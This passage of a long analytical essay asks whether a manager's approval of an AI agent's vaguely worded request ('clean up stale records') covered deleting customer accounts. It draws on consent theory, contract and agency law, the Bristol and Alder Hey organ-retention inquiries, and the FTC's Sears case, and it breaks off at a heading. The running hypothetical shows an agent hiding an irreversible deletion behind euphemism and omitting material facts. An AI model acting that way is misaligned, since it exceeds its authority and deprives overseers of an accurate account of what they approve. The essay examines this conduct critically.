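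For the manager whose team calls dormant accounts "stale records", whether the approval covers deleting them depends on what the agent could read. If the team uses the phrase that way in messages open to the agent, the evidence supports the deletion. If the team uses it only in conversation, the agent lacks the evidence it needs, and the deletion falls outside the consent. This second result is odd, because the manager knew that the accounts would be deleted and meant to allow it.

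### Objections to the evidential account

Ichikawa's main objection is that Dougherty confuses a lack of consent with a failure to check for it. In Ichikawa's example, you ask to use his back yard to meet a few friends while he is away. He nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out his words. Dougherty's principle implies that Ichikawa's consent doesn't cover the gathering, because for all you could hear, he might have been saying "yes, but only if it's just you".

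Ichikawa thinks the owner did consent, and that you have a separate duty to make sure he did. If you go ahead without checking, you take a reckless risk of violating his property rights, but you don't violate them.

He also points out that, on Dougherty's view, a doctor's research can change what a patient has consented to. Suppose a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor then learns enough about the patient's way of speaking to be confident that the agreement covered a biopsy. The biopsy comes within the scope of the consent only once the doctor has learned this, although the patient has done nothing more.

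Woodard raises the related problem that the Due Diligence Principle makes it hard to separate whether there was consent from whether the person who relied on it was to blame.

Her other main objection is that the principle is demanding and hard to apply. Anyone using it has to know which evidence both sides must reasonably accept, how burdensome further checks would be, and how much is at stake. People in real disputes disagree about these facts, which philosophers can stipulate in their examples. The retailer and the supplier, for instance, would probably disagree about whether the habits of database engineers are evidence of what a manager means.

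Ichikawa's view seems better for the manager who knew the team's usage, because the company lost data that its manager knowingly gave up. If the agent had no sign of that usage, the company can complain that the agent took a risk with its data, and it has good reason to restrict the agent, but the manager had still permitted the deletion. Dougherty himself had treated due diligence as a separate duty in his paper on sexual consent, *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*. Under such a duty, an agent should still ask before it acts whenever the meaning of a yes is in doubt.

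### When each side means something different

Contract law has detailed rules for deciding between two people's understandings of the same words. The American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the rules of American common law in its Restatements, which aren't statutes but are often followed by courts. A manager who approves a plan isn't usually making a contract with the agent, so these contract rules apply to the storage case mainly by analogy. They could apply directly to the contract between the retailer and the supplier.

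Contract law generally judges agreement by what people say and do, not by what they privately intend. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. A supplier might cite this case against a manager who privately took the wording to mean duplicates. But both sides in *Lucy* knew the document was about a farm, whereas the two sides in the storage dispute disagree about what the document was about.

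Section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts deals with that kind of dispute. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints the section, which provides that:

- If both sides gave the words the same meaning, that meaning applies.
- If they gave the words different meanings, one side's meaning prevails when that side did not know of the other's meaning and the other side knew of theirs. The same is true when one side had no reason to know of the other's meaning and the other had reason to know of theirs.
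- In all other cases neither side is bound by the other's meaning, even if this leaves them with no agreement.

The first rule applies to the manager who knew the team's usage. A Restatement illustration describes a contract for horsemeat scraps with at least 50% protein. Both sides know that their trade treats 49.5% as 50%, so scraps with 49.5% protein satisfy the contract. Similarly, if the manager and the agent both used "stale records" to mean dormant accounts, it doesn't matter that outsiders wouldn't use the term that way.

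For the manager who was thinking of duplicates, the result depends on who had reason to know about the misunderstanding. If only the agent did, the approval covers duplicates, as the manager meant. If only the manager did, it covers the accounts, as the agent meant. If both or neither did, the agent's meaning does not bind the manager.

The supplier's best argument is the link to the full command. Under the Restatement, courts interpret all the writings in a transaction together and give exact terms more weight than general ones. The command named the customer table exactly. However, the preference for exact terms only helps courts choose between reasonable interpretations, and does not override evidence of what the parties meant. The Restatement's comments justify this preference on the grounds that people often use general language without realizing how much it covers, and tend to pay more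 attention when the language is exact. That reasoning doesn't apply to exact language that the manager never saw.

The link could still show that the manager had reason to know what the agent meant, especially if the manager's job included checking commands. But the supplier would win under section 201 only if the agent had no reason to know of the misunderstanding. If both sides had reason to know of it, the company has not agreed to lose the accounts.

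### Reading doubtful words against their author

Under Section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, when a term has more than one reasonable meaning, courts generally prefer the one that works against the side that supplied the words. The agent wrote "stale records", so the narrower meaning of that phrase would apply.

*Joyner v. Adams*, decided by the North Carolina Court of Appeals in 1987, shows the limits of this rule. Under an amended lease, a developer would owe extra rent for earlier years unless he had developed all of the land by 30 September 1980. By then every lot but one had a building. The developer had graded the last lot and put in water and sewer lines. The landowner thought the lease required the developer at least to be ready to start building on every lot. Local property dealers called a lot "developed" once it was ready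 for construction, and the developer had understood the requirement that way.

The trial judge found that the two sides had meant different things, then decided against the developer, reasoning that he had drafted the amendment, and awarded the landowner $93,695.75. The appeals court held that this was a mistake because the judge should first have determined whether either side knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant. The court also saw no evidence that the developer rather than the landowner had chosen the words, and both were experienced and had negotiated the clause closely.

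It gave three reasons for reading words against their author. Authors are more likely to have protected their own interests, they are more likely to have reason to know where the wording is uncertain, and they may have left it obscure on purpose. The second reason fits the storage request well, because the agent chose every word and the manager could only accept or refuse. The first fits less well, because the agent is supposed to serve the company, although the agent's supplier may benefit if its requests go through without delay.

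Section 206 does not apply when both sides understood the words the same way. A manager who knew that "stale records" meant dormant accounts can't invoke the section later to claim that the approval covered only duplicates.

### What the agent could reasonably take the manager to want

The contract rules were made for people who may have opposing interests. An agent is supposed to act for its principal, and agency law has its own test for what the principal has authorized. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act as it does (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

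Under Section 2.02, quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), actual authority covers what the principal has indicated or implied, along with anything necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by an expression, it must go by that meaning. Otherwise, it must read the expression as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of, and its fiduciary duty to act loyally in the principal's interests.

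In one of the casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement for them. But the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has added a clause sending any claim about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign an agreement with that clause, because Paul's instruction to buy books gave Adam no reason to think that Paul wanted to give up an unrelated right to a trial.

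The supplier could argue that the manager approved the aim of freeing storage, and that deleting the accounts achieved it. But moving old accounts to a cheaper archive would also have freed storage, so the deletion was not necessary. A reasonable person would not call it incidental either, since the accounts were worth far more to the retailer than the space they took up.

Section 2.02 applies most naturally when the principal writes the instructions and the agent interprets them. In the storage case, the agent wrote the request and the manager only clicked to approve it, so the agent learned nothing new about what the manager thought "stale records" meant. If an agent could rely on a generous reading of its own request, it could extend its authority by wording the request vaguely.

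Agency law also requires more specific consent when a principal agrees to something that would otherwise breach the agent's fiduciary duty. The consent must concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal can reasonably expect, and the agent must deal fairly and disclose the material facts. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, contrasts this with the general agreement that sets up an agent's role, which can leave many possible actions unspecified. DeMott compares consent to a breach with a victim's consent to an intentional wrong such as an assault, which counts only if the victim was in fact willing for the conduct to occur.

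A clumsy deletion is not necessarily disloyal, so this stricter rule may not apply to the storage case. It could apply if the supplier gained from the deletion at the company's expense, for instance by charging for every gigabyte its agent freed. Approval of "clean up stale records" would then be much too general to count as consent.

### Applying the rules to both managers

The table shows whether, under each rule, the approval covered deleting the dormant accounts. It treats deleting duplicates and deleting customer accounts as different kinds of act.

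| Rule | Manager thinking of duplicates | Manager who knows the team's usage |
|---|---|---|
| Giver's intention | No | Yes |
| Successful communication | No | Yes, if the agent understood the click that way |
| Due Diligence Principle | No | Yes, if the agent's evidence supported that meaning |
| Contracts § 201 | No, unless only the manager had reason to know of the misunderstanding | Yes |
| Contracts § 206 | No, if both meanings are reasonable | Does not arise |
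| Agency § 2.02 | No, unless the agent reasonably thought the manager meant accounts | Yes, if the agent knew the usage or reasonably inferred it |

In the original example, the rules all give the same result for the manager who was thinking of duplicates. They can give different results if the agent's mistake was reasonable. Suppose the team's messages regularly call dormant accounts "stale records". The agent has read these messages, but a new manager hasn't, and the agent has no sign that the manager is new. The new manager did not intend to permit the deletion, so under the first two views the approval didn't cover it. Under Dougherty's principle, the approval could cover it because the evidence supports the team's meaning, although the agent might have needed to ask before such a large deletion. Under agency law, the agent would probably have had authority. Section 201 would also favour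 the agent if the new manager had reason to know the team's vocabulary.

Manson's *The Scope of Consent* suggests a reason for deciding against the new manager. People can communicate briefly because they share background knowledge, and anyone who departs from it ought to make that known. A customer who wants five tiny apples has to ask for tiny ones. In a team that uses "stale records" for dormant accounts, a manager who means something else should say so. If the company has no such usage, the agent that uses the phrase for customers should explain what it means.

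The rules also give different results when the parties agree by luck. Suppose the manager and the agent both meant dormant accounts, but the agent had never seen the team's usage and had no good reason to expect the manager to understand. Under section 201, the shared meaning applies, however it came about. Agency law requires a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, so the agent seems to lack actual authority, although the company could still accept the deletion afterwards. Here contract law is closer to Ichikawa and agency law to Dougherty. The rules serve different purposes, since section 201 determines what the parties agreed to, whereas the test of authority also guides an agent that can't be sure.

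None of these rules settles whether the approval was valid. The manager who knew that accounts would be removed, but not that some held credit, approved the act and was mistaken about a fact. Under section 157 of the Restatement of Contracts, people who carelessly miss a fact can still undo an agreement, unless they failed to act in good faith and in line with reasonable standards of fair dealing. But under section 154, people bear the risk of a mistake if they knew their knowledge was limited and treated it as sufficient. So not opening the link would not automatically count against this manager, but deciding that the details weren't worth reading might.

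### Can an AI agent have reason to know?

Several of these rules depend on what the agent knew or had reason to know, and it is unclear whether an AI system knows anything in the way a person does. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, looks to agency law for guidance on what happens when an agent exceeds its authority, but warns against treating AI systems as if they were human.

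Gervais and Nay argue that courts don't need to settle whether AI systems have minds. The law already infers intentions from conduct and attributes them to corporations, which have no minds. American statutes also recognize contracts made by "electronic agents" even when no person reviews them at the time. The decision to use the system for such transactions supplies the necessary intent. Gervais and Nay cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who say the law can deal with something that lacks intentions by ascribing an intention to it or by holding actors to an external standard, usually reasonableness. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also proposes a legal fiction for tracing responsibility through AI systems that are not legal persons.

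"Reason to know" already works much like an external standard. We can ask what a competent person would have concluded from the information the agent had, without asking whether the agent reached that conclusion.

In the storage case, the agent had written a command that named the customer table, so it had information showing that the plan would delete customers' data. That alone doesn't show it had reason to know what the manager thought, but it had also chosen the words "stale records", which don't mention customers, and had no sign that the manager had opened the command. A competent database engineer with this information would have realized that the manager might have something harmless in mind. By that standard the agent had reason to know of the misunderstanding, so the supplier can't rely on the exception in section 201.

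Someone could also test this by giving the same model the request without the command and asking what a retail manager would probably take it to mean. If the model answered "duplicates and temporary entries", the supplier could hardly argue that its system was unable to foresee the mistake. The answer would not show that the agent had considered the question when it wrote the request, but that would matter only for proving actual knowledge.

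The agent's logs can supply other evidence. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, imagines a lawyer wanting to put an AI agent on the witness stand to ask what it knew and assumed when it turned a loose instruction into specific ones. The agent's digital trail may partly answer this. A log of the messages and tables the agent had opened is good evidence of what information it had, but weaker evidence of how it interpreted that information. In the case of the manager who knew the team's usage, such a log is probably enough, because it would show whether the agent had come across the phrase in the team's messages.

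Attribution is harder when one component writes the command and another writes the summary for the manager. The component that wrote "stale records" may never have received the table's name. If each component were assessed separately, a supplier could avoid having reason to know anything by dividing the work. It makes more sense to assess the system as a whole, just as courts sometimes combine what a corporation's employees know. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) proposes formal measures of what a company that uses AI knows, which courts and auditors could examine.

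Attributing an agent's knowledge to the company can also work against the company. Under section 5.03 of the agency Restatement, a principal dealing with third parties is treated as knowing what its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute reports that a federal appeals court applied this rule to homeowners whose roofers had opened packages of shingles with purchase terms printed on the wrapping, so the homeowners could not plead ignorance of the terms. A retailer might also be unable to tell its customers that it didn't know what its agent was deleting. But the rule doesn't mean the manager understood the request, so it would be strange for the supplier to use its own agent's knowledge to prove that the manager had approved the deletion.

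Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat agency law as a specification of the harms that engineers should prevent, and argue against applying it directly to software. Their solution relies partly on APIs, the interfaces programs use to make requests of one another. They also propose explanations that let users correct or prevent an agent's actions.

Following that approach, a retailer could set up its database to reject any deletion from the customer table unless the text the manager approved mentions customer accounts. "Clean up stale records" would fail this check, so no one would need to argue about what the agent knew. But an agent could pass the check by naming the right table and still leave out the unspent credit the company owes.

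## How have courts and inquiries judged consent given to vague or softened wording?

The fullest public record of a dispute over a vague approval concerns the word "tissue". British hospitals asked the parents of dead children to sign forms allowing doctors to keep "tissue" after a post-mortem. Pathologists then kept whole hearts and brains. Two public inquiries and a High Court judge examined the practice, and they judged the parents' agreement differently.

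### "Tissue" on the Bristol forms

In 1998 the British government announced an inquiry into children's heart surgery at Bristol between 1984 and 1995. Robert Anderson, a professor of heart anatomy, told the panel in September 1999 that hospitals around the country held large collections of children's hearts.

According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Interim Report* (2000), 265 of the children who died after heart surgery at Bristol had a post-mortem. Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, ordered 220 of these, and the parents could not legally refuse. The other 45 were hospital post-mortems, for which the hospital asked parents to sign a form. The inquiry found the signed form, or a written record of consent, for 41 of them. A considerable number of parents who believed they had never agreed had done so.

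The wording of consent forms varied between hospitals. At Killingbeck Hospital in Leeds, parents agreed to the removal of "amounts of tissue" for treating other patients and for education and research. Alder Hey, the children's hospital in Liverpool, used a similar form. The form at Guy's Hospital in London listed "tissue, organs, bones and eyes", so it was possible to name organs at the time.

Pathologists needed about ten days to harden a heart in preservative before they could examine it properly, so many families held the funeral without it. Pathologists then often kept the heart for teaching or research. Once the practice became public, 231 parents asked the Bristol hospitals about their children, and the hospitals had kept organs from 140 of those children.

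The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry concluded that most people would not describe a heart as tissue, though some professionals did. In its review of the law, it also noted that Black's Medical Dictionary treated tissues as the simple elements that make up organs, while a 1995 Nuffield Council on Bioethics report counted organs as tissue. The Human Tissue Act 1961, which governed hospital post-mortems, did not define "tissue" or "organ".

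The word "retention" was almost as unclear. To the Bristol pathologist Jem Berry, it meant holding something back when staff closed the body and returned it to the family. Others used it to mean keeping an organ for years. In 1985 a colleague wrote that coroners could not permit the retention of tissue for research. Pathologists could read this as a warning against taking too much, and continue storing what they had properly taken.

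The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry concluded that parents had often agreed to hospital post-mortems "without any real understanding of what was involved", as its chairman put it (Kennedy (2000), in *Letter to the Chief Medical Officer for England*). It said this was partly because the forms did not explain that "tissue" could include a whole organ, and described its possible uses only in the most general terms. Parents also signed when they were in great distress, usually without advice.

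This finding concerns what the parents understood, but it doesn't settle whether their signatures had legal effect, because the 1961 Act did not require consent. A hospital could go ahead if, after reasonable enquiry, it had no reason to believe a relative objected. But a parent who thinks a hospital wants to keep a few small samples would not know to object to its keeping a heart.

### Why the forms stayed vague

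The doctors who gave evidence at Bristol mostly defended the vagueness as kindness. Michael Green, a pathologist who qualified in 1960, said his teachers had told him to be courteous and ask permission, but to leave out the details because "it will upset the relatives and they might refuse consent". This advice had two motives. Sparing relatives pain is a reason to speak gently, but it is the wish to avoid a refusal that gives a reason to keep them from knowing what they are deciding. The same vague word served both motives, so nobody had to ask which one was the reason for using it.

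Berry tried to change the Bristol forms in 1985, after the local ethics committee insisted on specific written consent for research. A solicitor worried about asking the mother of a newly dead baby for permission to cut up the body for medical science. An administrator doubted that the new wording was any more sympathetic. The revised forms came into use in 1988, and the hospitals did not revise them again until 1996, when they made clear that doctors might keep a whole brain or heart.

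The staff who presented the forms did not always explain the wording. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which handled adult deaths, a patient affairs officer who had previously been the hospital's cashier presented them. She understood that "tissues" could mean an entire organ, although nobody had expressly told her, but she never explained this to relatives.

Kennedy called the attitude behind this "arrogance born of indifference" (Dyer, 2000, *Doctors' arrogance blamed for retention of childrens' organs*). That seems too harsh for Berry, who spent two years trying to get a clearer form. But it fits the profession's wider assumption, which the inquiry also criticized, that parents were better off without the details and would be grateful if they knew what doctors were doing.

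Parents differed on whether they would have let doctors keep their child's heart. Susan Francombe, whose daughter Rebecca died, told the inquiry that she would have agreed if keeping the heart could help another baby, and that what shocked her was that nobody had asked. Janice Wilcox believed that the heart is the soul of the person, and would not have let doctors keep her son's for any purpose. Both kinds of parent signed a form that said "tissue", so the hospital could not tell from a signature whether a parent would have agreed to its keeping the heart.

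### Alder Hey and the change in the law

Anderson's evidence led to a separate inquiry at Alder Hey, chaired by the barrister Michael Redfern. The health secretary, Alan Milburn, presented the inquiry's report to the House of Commons in January 2001. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the hospital's collections included more than 2,000 children's hearts and more than 1,500 stillborn babies or foetuses.

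Franker consent forms would not have prevented many of these organ removals, because the pathologist, Professor van Velzen, ignored parents' answers. Between 1988 and 1995, he ordered the removal of every organ from every child who had a post-mortem, even when parents had explicitly refused a full examination. He also lied to parents, other doctors and hospital managers.

An Alder Hey manager told the Bristol inquiry that staff had assumed that consent to a hospital post-mortem included consent to keep tissue, including organs for teaching and research. Staff had probably not discussed this with parents in any detail, if at all. In 1999 a pathologist who reviewed the hospital's collection wrote that his profession had only recently begun to recognize that parents might not have meant organs when they agreed to "tissue" on the forms.

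Redfern's inquiry found that the hospital had obtained many of the hearts without consent. *What have we learnt from the Alder Hey affair?*, an editorial in a British medical journal, lists flagrant violations of the 1961 Act among the inquiry's conclusions. Herbert reported in the New Zealand Herald that the inquiry also rejected the defence that doctors had acted in the parents' best interests. O'Neill's point about the logic of "tissue" and "organs" supports these parents, but the inquiry also criticised staff for ignoring refusals and for failing to ask for consent at all.

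A census found that hospitals across England held about 105,000 organs, and that they had kept at least 16,500 organs and tissues from coroners' post-mortems in apparent breach of the law. Milburn told Parliament that the consent forms "talk of taking tissues when they often mean taking organs" and that they recorded a lack of objection rather than informed consent. He promised a law that would require hospitals to specify organs and tissues and make it a crime to ignore the need for consent.

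The Human Tissue Act 2004 makes consent the basic requirement outside a coroner's investigation, and the Human Tissue Authority (HTA) enforces the Act through licences. Its report on Bradford Royal Infirmary, HTA (2025), lists making a post-mortem examination, removing material from a body and storing a body as separate activities. Under the old system, many doctors thought the single phrase "post-mortem" covered everything that followed.

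The Bristol panel and Parliament both responded to the ambiguity of "tissue" by using even more general terms, not by defining the word more carefully. The panel wrote "human material" throughout its report, and the 2004 Act uses "relevant material". A general term is sensible in a statute, which has to cover everything from a heart to a slide, but a parent asked for consent needs to know which of those things the hospital wants.

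Better forms also depend on good records, because clear wording doesn't help if nobody can match a specimen to its form. The HTA's *Royal Liverpool University Hospital inspection report* (2026) describes a July 2025 visit to a different Liverpool hospital, where staff could not fully trace some tissue from post-mortems. The report warns that the hospital might be storing some of this tissue without consent for its continued retention.

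Dewar and Boddington later argued that the Alder Hey report was confused in five ways. They thought that a long cultural history of horror at the misuse of bodies had affected its reasoning, and that it mixed up redress for past wrongs with policy for the future. They also thought it was muddled about the value of burying a body whole, justified future collections inconsistently, and used the word "respect" loosely.

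Two of these criticisms affect what the case shows about consent. If horror explains the condemnation, the case might be a poor guide to approvals that don't involve dead children. However, the argument about the forms requires only that a reader takes "tissue" to mean samples while the hospital takes it to mean hearts. The criticism about past and future is harder to answer, because a good reason for requiring future forms to name organs does not prove that the earlier signatures permitted nothing. A court might still decide that they had permitted a great deal.

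### A father's signature in court

The Alder Hey families settled their claims in January 2003 after mediation. Parents from other hospitals went to trial the following year in *AB & Ors v Leeds Teaching Hospital NHS Trust*. The judge, Gage (2004), heard three test cases chosen from a register of 2,140 claims.

One case concerned Rosina Harris, who was born 12 weeks early in October 1995 and died three days later. Her father, David, signed a form agreeing to a post-mortem to verify the cause of death and study the effects of treatment, "which may involve retention of tissue for laboratory study". Another clause allowed tissue to be removed for treating other patients and for education and research.

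Pathologists removed Rosina's heart, lungs, brain and spinal cord. Her parents had her cremated a week after her death, while the hospital still had the organs. They learned this from a letter in May 2001.

Both parents took "tissue" to mean small samples. Karen Harris told a junior doctor that doctors could take samples but must put any organs back. Her husband told the consultant, Dr Clifford, that the couple agreed as long as doctors took only samples and returned Rosina "whole". Clifford could not remember the conversation, but the judge concluded that it had happened and that Clifford had taken "whole" to mean that the body would look complete and unmarked.

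Each side misunderstood a word the other had used. The father thought he had protected his daughter's organs, while the doctor thought he had been asked about her appearance. A condition in the approver's own words helps only if the other side checks what it means. In the storage case, a manager might reply, "Fine, as long as it doesn't affect customers", meaning that the agent must not touch their accounts. If the agent took this to mean "as long as the shop's website stays online", it would make Clifford's mistake.

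Gage held that consent to a post-mortem includes consent to its proper procedures. If pathologists needed to remove organs and keep them for examination to find the cause of death properly, the 1961 Act required no further consent. Gage also rejected the parents' claim that the hospitals had wrongfully interfered with their children's bodies, partly because the pathologists had removed the organs lawfully and partly because no English court had recognized such a claim.

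This part of the ruling rests on the word "post-mortem", which names a medical examination with known steps, and not on any finding that "tissue" means organs, so it is less of a defeat for people who object to vague wording than it looks. The ruling also covers only examinations done for diagnosis. Gage said that the position would have been different if the examination had also been meant to supply organs for treatment, education or research, and he was satisfied that this was not so in the cases before him. Many of the hearts in the national collections had been kept for those purposes, so his ruling on the examination doesn't show that the parents of those children had agreed to the collections.

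He then held that doctors asking for consent had a duty to explain the procedure, including that pathologists might keep organs. In his view, agreeing to a post-mortem was considerably different from agreeing to the keeping of organs. Although the Act required only that relatives not object, they still had to know what was being proposed.

The hospitals appealed to the professional standard, replying that almost every doctor in the country had not mentioned organs to families. Gage refused to accept this practice as a rule for every family. Doctors had followed it without considering what each family could bear. He doubted that it spared parents much distress, since they already knew the body would be cut open.

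He also rejected the argument that doctors couldn't describe the examination in advance because they didn't yet know which organs it would involve. They could have asked parents to let the pathologist keep "any organ" needed to establish the cause of death. That wording is as general as "tissue" and leaves open which organs the pathologist will need, but a parent who reads it knows that organs are involved. The form was therefore at fault because "tissue" led ordinary readers to think of something smaller than an organ, and this could have been fixed without a long list of organs.

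The Harrises still lost because their claim was for psychiatric injury, and Gage decided that a reasonable paediatrician would not have foreseen such an injury to Karen Harris, whom he considered robust. That finding did not depend on what the couple had permitted. Denise Shorter, whose stillborn daughter's brain a hospital in Oxford had kept, succeeded in negligence and received £2,750. These results alone don't show that vague consent is good enough, so anyone using the case to argue that it is has to examine the reasons for each result.

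The trial also examined what the Harrises would have done if the wording had been clear. The hospitals argued that they would have agreed to the post-mortem anyway, because they wanted more children and needed to know whether Rosina's condition was inherited. Gage accepted that they would not have refused, but found that they would have either asked the hospital to return the organs for a later burial or delayed the funeral.

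This is a problem for the dealbreaker test, because the Harrises would have said yes on different terms. A vague request can take away a person's chance to set terms even if they would have agreed anyway. In the storage case, a manager who would have deleted the accounts after exporting the order histories has lost the chance to export them first, a loss the test doesn't cover.

### The nature of an act, and its risks or reasons

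The judgment separates permission for the examination from the quality of the explanation. English law had long drawn a similar distinction. If someone misdescribes the nature of an act, the other person's agreement usually doesn't count as consent to it. If they describe its nature correctly but mislead the person about its risks or the reasons for it, the consent usually stands, and the person has to bring a different kind of claim.

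*R v Williams* (1923) is the standard example of the first half of that rule. A singing teacher told a 16-year-old pupil that he needed to perform a procedure to improve her breathing, and had sexual intercourse with her. She did not resist, because she believed him. The court upheld his conviction for rape because she had agreed only to what she thought was a medical procedure, and so had not consented to sex.

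The leading case on risks is *Chatterton v Gerson*, reported in 1981. Miss Chatterton had severe pain around an operation scar, and Dr Gerson injected a solution near her spine to block the nerves. After a second injection she lost feeling in her right leg. She argued that her consent was not real because he had not properly explained the risks. The judge held that consent is real once the patient knows the nature of the procedure "in broad terms". A patient who complains only that the doctor left out the risks must sue for negligence. Miss Chatterton lost on both consent and negligence.

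The choice between these claims matters because touching someone without consent is a wrong even if it does no harm and the doctor meant well. A negligence claim requires proof that the doctor fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused an injury of a foreseeable kind. The Harrises' claim failed on that last requirement. A person limited to a negligence claim can therefore be wronged by being badly informed and still receive no compensation.

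The "broad terms" test is easy to meet if a court describes the procedure broadly enough. "Surgery," for example, covers both removing a lump and removing a breast. The test works only if the description separates acts that a patient would regard as different in kind. The court in *Chatterton* did not need to decide how specific the description must be, because the patient knew she was having an injection to block her nerves.

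A person who agrees to something described in mild or technical words may or may not understand its nature. In *Corn v. French* (1955), a woman had signed a hospital form for a "mastectomy", the removal of a breast. She testified that she did not know the word and that her doctor had told her he was going to make a test. He removed her breast. The Supreme Court of Nevada did not treat her signature as conclusive proof of consent and sent the case back for trial. If she was right about what the doctor had said, she had misunderstood the nature of the operation, although the form named it exactly.

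In *Madrigal v. Quilligan* (1978), ten women of Mexican origin sued over their sterilization at a public hospital in Los Angeles. Staff had used the softer phrase "tubes tied" for the operation, and some of the women believed that a doctor could later untie the tubes. The federal judge ruled against them, blaming a breakdown in communication and accepting that the doctors had believed in good faith that the women had agreed.

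The better view is that permanence was part of the nature of that operation, not only one of its consequences. As the women could argue, a reversible operation is a form of contraception and an irreversible one ends a person's ability to have children, so the two differ in kind. A doctor could reply that the women knew the operation would stop them from having children and were mistaken only about how long the effect would last, so their mistake, like Miss Chatterton's, concerned a consequence. But the everyday meaning of "tied" suggests something that a person can undo, so the word gave a false idea of the feature that makes sterilization such a serious decision.

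The judge's reliance on good faith is also open to question, because Clifford acted in good faith too, and a doctor can be blameless and still lack consent.

In the storage request, "clean up" and "records" hide the nature of the act, while "stale" misleads the manager about the reason for it. If the manager knows that the plan deletes customer accounts but infers from "stale" that they are worthless, the consent would still be valid under the traditional rule. Leaving out the unspent credit is also more like failing to disclose a risk. The seven-day limit on backups raises the same problem as "tied", because the manager may think the company can undo the deletion.

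### A case about data

In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, applied similar reasoning to software. The retailer Sears had invited visitors to its websites to join an online community and offered them $10 to install a program that would track their "online browsing".

The program recorded the websites people visited. According to the FTC's complaint, it also recorded the contents of their shopping carts, online bank statements, prescription records, video rentals, library borrowing histories and some details of their email. Sears had disclosed this in a licence agreement, but the description began around the 75th line of a scrolling text box.

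The FTC argued that the full extent of the tracking would have mattered to consumers deciding whether to install the program, and that Sears had not disclosed it adequately. No user had to testify about what they had understood "online browsing" to mean. Sears settled, agreeing to destroy the data and to describe any such tracking in future prominently and separately from the licence agreement.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on consent. Under consumer law, a practice need only be likely to mislead people, which is easier to prove than that a particular person did not consent. The case still closely resembles the storage request. Looking at a bank statement on a website is a kind of online browsing, much as a customer account is a kind of record. An accurate description was available to anyone who looked for it, but the FTC did not accept that including it in the licence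 made up for the short description people had relied on.

### When the general word covered the act

The vagueness of the wording does not explain why the cases were decided differently. In Gage, the court held that "post-mortem" covered removal of the heart, although the term is vague about what happens to the heart. The Nevada court would not assume that even an exact term, "mastectomy", settled what the patient had agreed to.

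In the English cases, a general word covered an act if the person knew they were agreeing to what the word named, and the act was a proper part of it. For example, removing an organ can be a necessary step in finding out why a child died, and an injection was the treatment Miss Chatterton expected. A general word did not cover acts that served a different purpose, such as building a teaching collection, or acts of a different kind from what the person had in mind. *Madrigal* fits this pattern only if permanence was merely a consequence of the operation, which is the weakest point in the decision.

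On this reasoning, the manager who was thinking of duplicates did not permit the deletion of the accounts. Database maintenance, unlike a post-mortem, is not a single procedure with known steps, and deleting customers' accounts is not a proper part of clearing out duplicates. The deletion also wasn't necessary to free storage, whereas removing a heart can be necessary to find the cause of death.

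Some of the reasoning about bodies has to change before it applies to data. Gage had to apply the rule that nobody owns a corpse, so the parents had few rights that the hospitals could breach. A retailer has much clearer rights over its database, so its complaint does not depend on proving psychiatric injury. But the law protects people from unwanted touching more strictly than it protects companies from unwanted changes to their files. A court would also expect more of a manager reading a routine request at work than of a father signing a form on the morning after his daughter's death.

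That difference also weakens the best defence of soft wording. The Bristol doctors could argue that the word "heart" would hurt a grieving parent, but a manager doesn't need to be protected from the words "customer accounts". A request can still be general, as Gage suggested the doctors' request could have been, as long as it includes those words.

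## What if the approver understood the euphemism, or chose not to ask?

A manager can complain that "clean up stale records" was misleading only if it misled them. Four managers could click the same button in different states of mind:

- One decoded the phrase and knew that the agent would delete customer accounts.
- One suspected as much and avoided finding out.
- One was careless. Customers never came to mind, although a manager paying proper attention would have checked.
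- One was reasonably mistaken. For a year the agent had sent the same words every week and deleted only temporary files, so even a careful manager would have expected the same again.

In the running example, the manager who knows the team's usage understood the phrase, and the manager who suspected something but didn't open the link avoided finding out. The manager who was thinking of duplicates may have been careless or reasonably mistaken, depending on what else they had reason to notice. Either way, they permitted the same thing, because they did not have customer accounts in mind. Carelessness affects how much they are to blame, and so how much of the loss they should bear.

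### When the approver decoded the phrase

A manager who approves deleting "stale records", knowing that the phrase means dormant customer accounts, gives ordinary consent to deleting those accounts, no matter who chose the words. The consent covers only what the manager understood, so the unspent credit and the backup limit remain separate problems.

The company could still object to the wording. An auditor who reads the log a year later without knowing the team's usage will not realize that the agent deleted customers. That is a good reason to ban the phrase, but it doesn't undo the manager's consent.

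An approval click does not show whether the manager understood the euphemism. The most obvious other evidence is past usage, especially messages in which the manager used the phrase to mean customer accounts. A reply such as "Fine, most of them will never shop here again" can also settle the matter, because it makes sense only if the manager was thinking of people.

Inferring what the manager understood from their later conduct requires more care. If they take the dormant customers out of next year's sales forecast before anyone has reported the deletion, they evidently knew. Silence is much weaker evidence, because a manager who doesn't know about the deletion would also be silent. Accepting the loss after finding out doesn't show that the manager consented beforehand. They may be ratifying the deletion, which means accepting an act that was unauthorized when the agent did it.

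### The Church Committee

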